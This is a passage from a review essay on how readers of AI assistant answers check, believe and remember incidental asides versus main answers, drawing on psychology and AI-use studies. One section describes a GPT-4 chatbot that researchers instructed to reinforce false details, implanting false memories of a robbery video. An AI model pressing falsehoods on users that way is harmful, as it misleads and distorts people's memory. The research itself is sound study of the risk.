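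Accommodation can be only part of the explanation, because it does not cover asides that a sentence states outright, such as the date 1788 or the subordinate clauses in Baker and Wagner's experiments.

### Close enough to pass

Readers may also check a word only roughly against what they know. This explanation, known as partial matching, fits the Moses illusion well because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, each with a well-known story about water. More generally, some researchers argue that understanding comes in degrees and that people often settle for what Lombardi Vallauri calls a "good-enough representation" of a sentence.

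If attention makes the comparison stricter, readers should catch a near miss more easily in a main answer than in an aside, but should notice a gross error in either. This would explain why Syrett and Koev's participants so rarely accepted the claim that Australia is a planet. The date 1788 is a near miss. The remark about pressure cookers may be one too, even though it states the opposite of the truth, because it sounds right with either "raising" or "lowering" as the verb.

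Partial matching also fits Baker and Wagner's readers, who later recognised the false claims they had failed to mark. But it describes how a check fails without explaining why this should happen more often in asides. One of the other explanations, such as the reader's interest in the main answer, must account for where attention goes. Partial matching also can't explain why readers miss the error if they don't know the right date even roughly, since they have nothing to compare 1788 with.

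### Do people believe first and doubt later?

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues proposed that people cannot understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In one experiment, they told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. On this theory, readers would be particularly likely to believe a false aside, because they may hurry on to the main answer without stopping to reject it.

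Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to keep track of it. They cite a 2005 study in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that are informative when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who believe by default could recognise when to doubt, unless they were already monitoring what they heard.

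According to Kubsch, the psychologist Tobias Richter and colleagues found that readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Readers therefore seem to do some checking without deciding to, although slowing down at a claim is not the same as rejecting it.

People can also absorb false claims when they have attention to spare. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) played two crime reports to 74 psychology students in Brussels. A man and a woman took turns speaking, and the researchers told the students which speaker was giving false information. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"), a task meant to use up the effort that Gilbert thought disbelief required.

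All the students should have ignored the false statements, but they judged the perpetrator more harshly when those statements made the crime seem worse. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and it was no smaller among students who only listened (0.57) than among those who were counting verbs (0.48). This counts against Gilbert's explanation, since spare attention did not reduce the effect. But it also suggests that people's tendency to believe is stronger than Gilbert's experiments had indicated.

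Motivation made more difference than attention. In *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias?* (2024), Pantazi, Klein and Kissine repeated the task with 72 volunteers and offered half of them an extra five euros per report for proposing a fair prison term. False statements shifted judgements by 0.74 points without the bonus, on scales that mostly ran from 0 to 7, but the shift disappeared with it (−0.02). A memory test in the same experiment gave less clear results. In an online experiment with 284 people, high stakes helped only if they were in place while people were taking in the false information, and raising them afterwards did not undo the belief.

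These results support Sperber and colleagues' view that people are more vigilant when a claim matters to them. This vigilance may not protect readers from errors in asides, because they may find out that a claim matters only after they have read it. For example, someone may skim a remark about warfarin without scrutinizing it, then start taking the drug a month later.

People seem less credulous in research on news. In experiments around the world, they can generally tell true news from false, and when they are wrong, they are slightly more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

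The two sets of results may differ because the tasks did. Participants in the news studies were asked to judge whether the stories were accurate, while the students in Brussels followed a narrative and had to remember which voice to disbelieve. When Pantazi and colleagues presented statements in a list instead of a story, the tendency to believe them was significantly weaker. The news results are good evidence against the idea that people believe whatever they read, but an aside in an AI answer usually appears in the middle of a paragraph, and nobody asks the reader to judge its accuracy.

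### Longer answers and more confident readers

The best evidence here from actual AI output is about answer length. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

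In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths for the same answer. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave the answer and stated how sure the model was, but gave no reasons. The 179 participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons.

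Longer explanations made people readier to say "correct" but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this skill with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

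Most participants could not have checked the content, because the academic questions were too hard for them. They chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models were often unsure, so the exact amount of overconfidence probably doesn't carry over to current assistants. The effect of length may be more lasting, because it depends on how people respond to text.

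However, the added text in these experiments gave reasons for the answer. A longer rationale might reasonably seem to strengthen an answer, unlike an aside such as the date of a first ascent. To test whether asides have the same effect, researchers would have to lengthen answers with asides alone.

### Does trust spread from the main answer?

A reader who is satisfied with the main answer may also trust the claims around it. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether this happens, because participants rated only the answer. A direct test would pair the same aside with a main answer that readers could recognise as right or with one they could recognise as wrong, then ask whether they believed the aside. It would need both true and false asides to show whether a good main answer makes readers worse at telling them apart or just more likely to believe any aside. None of the experiments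 described so far did this.

Trust in the main answer may carry over to an aside, though the evidence for this is indirect. Sperber and colleagues say trust should ideally depend on the topic and the circumstances. For example, you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Making such distinctions takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of competence. They form these impressions quickly. In a 2006 study by Willis and Todorov, people's judgements of a face's trustworthiness after seeing it for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. Faces are very different from AI answers, but a reader could form a similarly broad impression from a precise figure such as 84 °C, and assume that the assistant knows Mont Blanc's history as well as the physics.

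Users often can't tell whether the main answer is right, so a wrong one could create that impression of competence just as well. An aside could also affect how much a reader trusts the main answer. Kubsch cites research showing that people prefer confident sources until something, such as an error, shows that the confidence is unwarranted. A reader who knows how pressure cookers work might catch the false remark and start to doubt the 84 °C.

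### What a human speaker would give away

A mountain guide who knew the physics but was unsure of the history might pause before the date, or say "1788, I think". These signals are useful because they show which claim is in doubt. In the specimen answer, nothing in the wording marks the date as less reliable than the boiling point.

Steyvers and colleagues found that much of the information about a model's uncertainty can fail to reach the reader. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure. When the researchers had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording, so readers do respond to signs of doubt in the text, at least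 for main answers.

A guide who keeps inventing dates will also eventually get a reputation for it. The company behind an assistant has a reputation too, but that doesn't help a user much in deciding which sentence to doubt. Some assistants provide sources, which helps, although Kubsch points out that a fabricated reference looks the same as a real one.

Kubsch argues that training makes the problem worse, because developers optimise models to produce text that people like, and people like fluent, confident text. In his theory, readers examine a claim closely only once their doubt passes a threshold, and a confident tone can keep their doubt about a questionable claim below it. He uses this to answer Hugo Mercier, a co-author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, who has argued that people are generally hard to deceive. Kubsch agrees with Mercier about human communication, where speakers face consequences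 for misplaced confidence, but thinks the argument doesn't apply to text from a source with nothing at stake.

### Learning where a system is weak

Users might make up for these missing signals by learning from experience where a system goes wrong. According to Sperber and colleagues, even three-year-olds consider an informant's past accuracy when choosing whom to believe. Users also form views about where AI is unreliable. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, for example, doubted its mathematics. Someone who has seen an assistant get several dates wrong may well become wary of its dates, however confidently it states them.

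But learning of this kind needs feedback, and asides provide little of it. People often act on a main answer, and sometimes find out that it was wrong when the code fails to run or the pasta is still hard. A user who is given a wrong date for the first ascent of Mont Blanc will probably never find out unless they look it up. Users could therefore learn roughly how reliable an assistant's main answers are and apply that estimate to asides, where it may not hold. Asides also tend to change the subject, so experience with an assistant's answers about physics is a poor guide to its asides about history. And when a company replaces the model, some of what users have learned may no longer apply.

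The reply is strongest for people who already know the subject. A climber who often asks about mountains will notice some of the bad dates and learn to distrust the rest. A cook who asks the same assistant about boiling points will see the dates too, but has no way to learn that they are unreliable.

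## What do users of AI assistants actually check?

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether users of AI assistants check asides less than main answers. Researchers could do so by planting the same error in the main answer of one response and in an aside of another, then comparing how often readers caught it. The nearest evidence comes from records of real conversations, experiments in which people answered questions with an assistant's help, and people's own accounts of what they check. Most of these studies recorded whether people questioned an answer, but not which claim they questioned.

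### Errors planted in AI responses

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) describes two crowdsourcing studies in which researchers put isolated, easily detectable errors into the answers of a conversational search system. The researchers compared responses of different quality, but did not compare errors in the main answer with errors in incidental claims.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closer, because it reports results by where the fault fell. It examined the effect of an assistant asking the user a clarifying question before responding. Participants read responses with planted faults and could ask for changes. When the assistant had asked a question, participants named the fault in 23% of responses if it was close to what the question had covered, and in 37% if it was not.

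The experiments on human language would suggest the opposite, since a clarifying question draws attention to a topic and should make errors near it easier to catch. Participants may have assumed that the assistant had taken care of whatever it had asked about. But the result is only loosely relevant, because a claim's distance from the subject of a clarifying question doesn't necessarily show whether it is part of the main answer or an aside.

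In the study, people agreed with the faulty paragraph in 24% of the responses where they said they had noticed the problem, and in 92% of those where they had not. They noticed only 40% to 50% of the faults, so when they accepted a faulty paragraph, they had usually missed the fault rather than knowingly let it pass.

### Half a million replies

Biswas and Lin provide the largest body of evidence from ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity conversations that users had shared publicly. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats.

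A language model first identified the pairs in which the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. It then sorted these 368,644 pairs into checking, challenging and accepting. If a user both asks for a source and offers a correction, the pair counts as challenging. Accepting covers every user who carries on without visibly questioning the answer, even if they never say they agree.

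Checking and challenging made up 28.7% of these replies. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but only 81% of the accepting labels, so the true rate of checking and challenging could be somewhat higher. The review did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

The 28.7% rate counts replies, not claims. If a user replied "Are you sure?" to the specimen answer about Mont Blanc, the model would label the reply as checking, whether the user doubted the boiling point, the date of the first ascent or the whole answer. "Wasn't it 1786?" and "I thought it was 86 °C" would both count as challenging, although the first questions an aside and the second questions the main answer. A user who questions one claim and ignores three others also counts the same as a user who questions all four. If every answer contained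 four claims and every sceptical user questioned one, users would have questioned about 7% of claims. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether users check asides less closely than main answers.

Labelling each claim separately would help, but it would still miss checks that users make outside the chat. A user who looks up the answer elsewhere and leaves without replying does not appear in the data, because each pair requires a reply. If people tend to dispute main answers in the chat but look up side facts elsewhere, chat records would make side facts seem more neglected than they are.

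Users also had little to inspect in the answers. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but explicit web addresses in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, since a human check of about 20 flagged answers confirmed only 67% of them. After adjusting for this, answers with such language still outnumber those with a web address by about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack links that users could see on screen. An aside that begins "according to historians" can still look sourced when it has no link for the reader to open.

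The features of an answer were weak predictors of whether the user would question it. Biswas and Lin tried to predict users' reactions from features such as hedges, links and disclaimers, and scored 0.551 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the point in the conversation were slightly better, at 0.592. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted writing help (5.2%).

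### Supporting details that persuade

Supporting details can expose a wrong answer, but they can also make it more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The researchers let participants open any sources ChatGPT provided but asked them not to search the web. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those answers.

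Participants often wanted sources to verify the supporting details, but at first they rarely asked for them. ChatGPT gave sources in 17 of the 48 cases. When participants repeated the questions after seeing examples of useful prompts, the number rose to 30. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of checking individual facts.

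These participants checked details closely, but the main answer depended on those details. The size of the board, for example, is part of the calculation. If ChatGPT had added that Go was invented in Japan, when it comes from China, participants would not have needed to check that claim to answer the question.

In a second study, 308 adults in the United States answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta was right half the time. Its responses gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

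| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, the AI assistant being tested, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that assistants provide.

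Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Some people clearly read the details and rejected the answer because of them. But most still agreed with it, even though the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the effect.

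An error in supporting material may therefore be easier to catch when it conflicts with the main answer. The false date of 1788 doesn't conflict with the answer, because the boiling point would be 84 °C no matter when someone first climbed Mont Blanc. Kim and colleagues also scored only participants' final answers, so anyone who answered correctly but believed a false detail in the explanation would have counted as a success. The experiment therefore shows how details affect belief in the answer, but not whether people believe the details.

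The results also suggest that longer answers can discourage questions. When Theta gave a correct answer without sources, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, and 28.2% did if it had one. Many participants who got no explanation may have been asking for one, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less. Each participant also saw four responses with links to sources, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any.

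### Habitual checkers and people who never check

How much people check may depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot for more information, press a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the study captured look-ups that chat records would miss.

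Of the participants, 82 looked something up on ordinary websites, rather than chatbots or AI-generated summaries, for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Participants were somewhat more likely to visit them if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this effect was less than a sixth as large as that of trust.

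Yazan and colleagues interpret trust as an existing attitude that influences whether people check. But they measured it after the task, so catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered participants' trust. The finding that many people either always or never looked things up does not depend on this measure, but it may partly reflect the setting, since participants had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were recording their browsing.

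The experiment also shows that chat records can miss much of the checking people do. Almost 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, but 72% opened at least one other source. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for just 1% of participants' visits to ordinary websites.

Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. The questions were difficult partly because sources disagreed. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and a quick search could support either 2000 or 2009, depending on the source's interpretation of the question.

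Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They were more likely than the others to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers, but no less likely to look things up.

If checking is mostly a habit, many users may check main answers and asides about equally, since people who never check will miss errors in both. But the experiment doesn't show that habitual checkers examine everything. Participants had to choose one of four options and earned a small bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to verify the main answer but not the asides. A record that someone opened a page about dolphins also doesn't show which sentence they were checking.

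### An error that "kind of doesn't matter"

The clearest example of someone checking a main point and ignoring a side error comes from Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*. They watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for tasks the participants had already planned, without telling them beforehand that the study was about verification. Participants thought aloud for half an hour, then answered interview questions.

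One participant read an AI summary of a paper to understand the dataset it described. She noticed that the summary said GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can process images. She let the error pass because "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing." She did check where the data came from, since that was what she wanted to know. She said she checked strictly for core tasks such as writing and was "softer" on side tasks.

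This fits the hypothesis that people check asides less, but she did notice the error and decided it was not worth correcting. Five other participants also accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. An experiment that counted detected errors would record these cases as successes, even though the participants did nothing about the errors. Leaving an error uncorrected may be harmless when the reader knows the right version, as she did.

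Participants were less cautious with some unfamiliar claims. One said she had never heard of the term "participatory impact" but concluded that it was probably useful. Another checked a quotation, found that it was genuine and did not check the next two. This weakly suggests that trust in one claim can extend to others in the same conversation, although this participant had verified the first quotation rather than trusting a main answer because it seemed right.

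Six participants said they put off checking information until they needed it for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the need may never arise. That seems especially likely for an aside, which a researcher may remember without ever putting it in a paper.

The sample was small, and people may check more when they are thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Kim and colleagues found that participants clicked on sources in 63.8% of cases in a think-aloud study but only 25.8% in an online experiment. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions that people put into words, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues say they could not see most quick decisions not to check. Those decisions probably matter most for incidental claims.

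### Checking according to the stakes

Surveys suggest that people check more when a mistake would matter. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output from language models. Of the 187 who had used one, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

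A quarter of the participants said that they decided whether to check based on the relevance of the information or the consequences of an error. For example, they checked facts for a university essay, but not simple facts, general knowledge or information that did not matter to them personally. Many asides in AI answers fit that description. One participant was also more likely to verify an answer that was difficult to judge unaided or seemed illogical.

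However, these decisions are about whole questions or tasks, so applying the same distinction to claims within an answer is an inference. Someone might check everything in an answer used for an essay and nothing in an answer about a film. That behavior would fit the survey results even if the person treated asides and main answers alike.

People may also overstate how much they check. Some participants said they always verified output but admitted elsewhere in the survey that they relied on AI summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two surveys had different participants and questions, so the gap between their results does not show which is closer to actual behaviour.

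### Specific details can reassure or arouse suspicion

Asides often contain names, dates and figures, which may make an answer more convincing or prompt people to check it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students described false AI output as "convincing", "specific" and "logical", qualities that the study links to accepting output without checking it. But early research for an interface called U-Lens suggests that very specific details can also make people suspicious. Some participants in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study deliberately checked references because they had encountered fabricated ones before, while others were reassured when references looked properly formatted.

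If readers distrust specific details, the gap between how closely they check main answers and asides could narrow or even reverse. A reader who has learned that assistants invent references may check a citation mentioned in passing more carefully than the general explanation it supports. But some participants in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study had asked the assistant to find relevant papers, so for them the references were the main answer.

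Even experts can overlook false details when nobody tells them to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. At first they rarely caught fabricated citation details, and one noticed only because the assistant had got the expert's own name wrong. When the researchers gave them a list of possible errors, five experts identified fabricated citation details. This resembles Baker's finding that a warning helped students notice the false claim about Ronald Reagan. The expert study shows that people can miss errors they are able to recognise when those errors are in peripheral details, but it doesn't show that they would have caught equally difficult errors in the main answer.

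The evidence from AI use weakly supports the hypothesis. The researcher who ignored the wrong model name is the most direct support, and the survey shows that people knowingly save their effort for information that matters. But participants in *Is That Clear?* caught fewer errors near the subject of a clarifying question, and many of Yazan and colleagues' participants either always or never looked things up. The gap could also be small because people check main answers so little.

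The studies also don't show whether people neglect asides because asides are off the question or because they seem unimportant. For example, a user who takes warfarin might ask how often to take ibuprofen, and the answer might add that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people on warfarin. If people decide what to check by importance, this user should check the warning at least as carefully as the dosing interval. If people check a claim less carefully just because it is off the question, the user may check the interval and skip the warning.

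## What happens in memory to an aside nobody checked?

Readers can remember an aside they never checked. Baker and Wagner's students, for example, recognised false claims that they had failed to underline. But recognising a claim a few minutes later doesn't mean believing it a month later. Suppose someone asks about boiling water on Mont Blanc and reads the false aside "first climbed in 1788". The date will do lasting harm only if they remember it, recall it as a fact rather than as something an assistant said, and keep believing it despite any correction. Psychologists have studied all of these steps, mostly with films, stories and trivia, and more recently with chatbots.

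### The barn that wasn't in the film

People can store a detail that a sentence merely takes for granted. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a short video of a car accident and then asked them ten questions. Half had to say how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". The other half got the same question without the barn. The video contained no barn, but a week later 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the second.

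The barn resembles an aside because the question was about speed, so students could answer it without thinking about the barn. Loftus suggested that people treat such a detail as new information and add it to their memory of the event. Another possible explanation is that the word "barn" simply sounded familiar a week later.

To test this, she showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. Some students answered only filler questions. A second group also answered direct questions about things not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A third group answered questions that took those things for granted, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, all the students answered the direct questions. The filler group said "yes" 8.4% of the time, the direct-question group 15.6%, and the third group 29.2%. Familiarity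 therefore explains only part of the effect.

A false detail can also distort a memory without replacing it. Loftus showed 40 students a video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then asked about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students who had been asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.9. Only 10% of each group gave the number from their question, and the averages still differed when those students were excluded. A reader might forget the exact figure in an aside and still have a worse estimate because of it.

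Most of Loftus's students did not report a barn. She also compared taking a detail for granted only with asking about it, and not with stating it outright. Giunta and colleagues compared taking a detail for granted with stating it outright in their cartoon experiment, and the results after a week were mixed.

### False facts from stories

Loftus studied memories of an event people had witnessed, whereas an aside such as the date of the first ascent of Mont Blanc adds to a reader's general knowledge. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories that included claims about the real world, some of them false, and then took a general knowledge test. They used the stories to answer the questions, whether the claims were true or false, and rereading the stories strengthened the effect. A week later, the effect was strongest for claims that had also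 come up in the first test. This suggests that an aside may last longer in memory if the reader repeats it to a friend the same evening.

People sometimes pick up false statements even when they know the right answer. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) gives "The capital of Russia is St. Petersburg" as an example of the false statements in this research. It reports that readers pick up falsehoods about well-known facts as well as obscure ones, even when researchers have tested the readers' knowledge directly.

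Warnings don't seem to help much either. In Marsh and Fazio (2006), *Learning errors from fiction*, students warned about errors relied on the stories as much as other students did, and making the stories easier to read did not help. Asking readers to look for errors after every sentence reduced this reliance, but according to Dreyer (2013), these readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. A warning did help Baker's students notice the error about Ronald Reagan, but noticing an error is a different measure from later using what a text said.

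Rapp and colleagues tested broader claims, for example that seat belts do not save lives or that mental illness is contagious. They gave 28 students a 19-page story whose characters discussed 16 such topics and were wrong about half of them. Afterwards the students judged whether statements on these topics were true "in everyday life", so they had no reason to answer as if the story were true. They made twice as many mistakes on the topics the characters had got wrong as on the others. In later experiments, students who had to correct errors as they read made far fewer mistakes.

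Beliefs of this kind do not necessarily weaken over time. *Stories in Action*, a review of research on narratives, describes a study in which false claims in a story about a kidnapping weakened readers' true beliefs. Readers tested two weeks later were more certain of their changed beliefs than those tested straight away.

Applying this research to AI answers is an inference, and the effect could be stronger or weaker there. People know that novelists make things up, whereas an assistant presents its asides as fact, which could make them easier to believe. But a story may absorb readers more than an answer about boiling points does. The experiments also compared stories with and without a false claim, not central claims with minor ones, so they show that people learn falsehoods in passing, but not that they learn them more readily than false central claims.

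### Losing track of where a claim came from

A reader who remembers that the date came from an AI assistant can still treat it with caution. Psychologists distinguish between remembering a piece of information and remembering its source, and they call the process of working out the source "source monitoring". Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account in 1993. On this account, memories don't come labelled with their source, so people have to infer it.

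Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, describe the clues people use, including what something looked or sounded like, when and where they came across it, how they felt and what they were thinking. If these clues are too vague, people rely on how familiar the information feels or how easily it comes to mind, and make more mistakes.

A reader who doesn't check an aside probably has few clues for remembering where it came from. Looking up the date of a mountain's first ascent would leave the reader with a search, a web page and perhaps a moment of doubt to remember. Reading past the date leaves much less, and an assistant's answers all look alike on the screen. The reader could then remember the claim but forget who made it.

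Readers in Marsh and colleagues' study knew they were using the stories to answer questions. Yet reading a story also made them more likely to believe that they had known its answers before the experiment, including wrong answers that people rarely gave without having read the story. Someone could similarly come to feel that they had always known that climbers first reached the summit of Mont Blanc in 1788.

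Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remember what came from an AI. They asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether the idea and the wording had been their own work or had involved AI, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for ideas.

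| Idea | Sentence | Source of idea correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 85 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 80 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 79 |

When participants had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they usually claimed the idea as their own. They identified its source less accurately than chance, but their confidence was only slightly lower than for work they had done alone. The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on, but remembered where the idea came from in only 39% of those cases.

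These participants were developing ideas rather than reading facts, and someone who only reads a date is unlikely to think they made it up. The finding is more relevant to a student who puts the aside into their own words in an essay and later remembers it as something they already knew. Readers might also misremember an assistant's claim as coming from a guidebook or a documentary, which may be more damaging if they trust those sources more. The experiment could not detect this because participants could only name themselves or AI as the source.

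Even a perfect memory for the source helps only if the reader doubts that source. Remembering that the date came from the assistant gives a user who trusts the assistant no reason to discount it.

### False memories after talking to a chatbot

Loftus has since helped to adapt her method to chatbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery in a shop. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without being questioned first. The other participants answered 25 yes-or-no questions before the test, five of them misleading. One group of 50 used a form, another used a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third used a chatbot that commented on their replies using GPT-4.

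In the memory test, participants then answered direct questions about five false details, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. The robbers had arrived on foot. The table shows the average share of these details that participants said they had seen.

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
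| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, all three kinds of questioning increased false memories, and the GPT-4 chatbot increased them the most. A week later, only the GPT-4 group still differed reliably from the control group. The gap between them had shrunk from 26 to 16 percentage points because false memories in the control group had nearly doubled. That group had come across the false details only in the first memory test, but Loftus's results with direct questions suggest this could be enough to create some false memories.

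All five falsehoods began as incidental details. For example, one question asked whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", which people could answer by thinking only about the camera. But the GPT-4 chatbot had instructions to reinforce the false version, and it usually added details. When one participant said there was a camera, the chatbot suggested the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

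The GPT-4 results therefore show what can happen when a chatbot insists on a falsehood, even one that the user has noticed. The form and the scripted chatbot are closer to an unchecked aside, because they mentioned each false detail only once. The form raised false memories by 11 points on the same day and the scripted chatbot by 16, but these differences were no longer reliable after a week.

A second experiment comes closer to ordinary use. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then did nothing further with it, while others read an honest or misleading AI summary or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each condition had 36 people and that the misleading AI mixed false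 points with true ones. The researchers then asked participants which points had appeared in the article. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points.

The misleading summary is the closest match to an AI answer with a false aside, and its effect is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The false points were incidental in that they were mixed with accurate information. But the researchers did not compare falsehoods about the main point with falsehoods in asides, so the experiment cannot show whether people are more likely to absorb those in asides.

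Both experiments measured confusion about sources. Participants who said "yes" were claiming to have seen something in the video or read it in the article, when it had come from the questions or the AI. An aside can mislead people without this confusion, because a reader may remember that the date came from an assistant and still believe it. The experiments with stories are a better guide to that risk because they tested what people believed about the world.

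The MIT Media Lab, where much of this work took place, says AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. Neither experiment shows that AI distorts memory more than people do, because neither included a human interviewer or discussion partner who spread the same falsehoods. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which false information influenced people's memories about as much when it came from a robot as when it came from other people.

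### Seeing the claim again

People are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before. Psychologists call this the truth effect. An aside can easily recur, for example if the assistant restates it in a later reply or the user copies it into their notes.

In *“Questioning” the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) showed 100 people 20 little-known claims for two and a half seconds each. One was that the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia. Participants then rated these claims and 20 new ones from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). The repeated claims averaged 4.13 and the new ones 3.65. Repetition generally increases belief in both true and false claims, so it doesn't change how well people tell the two apart.

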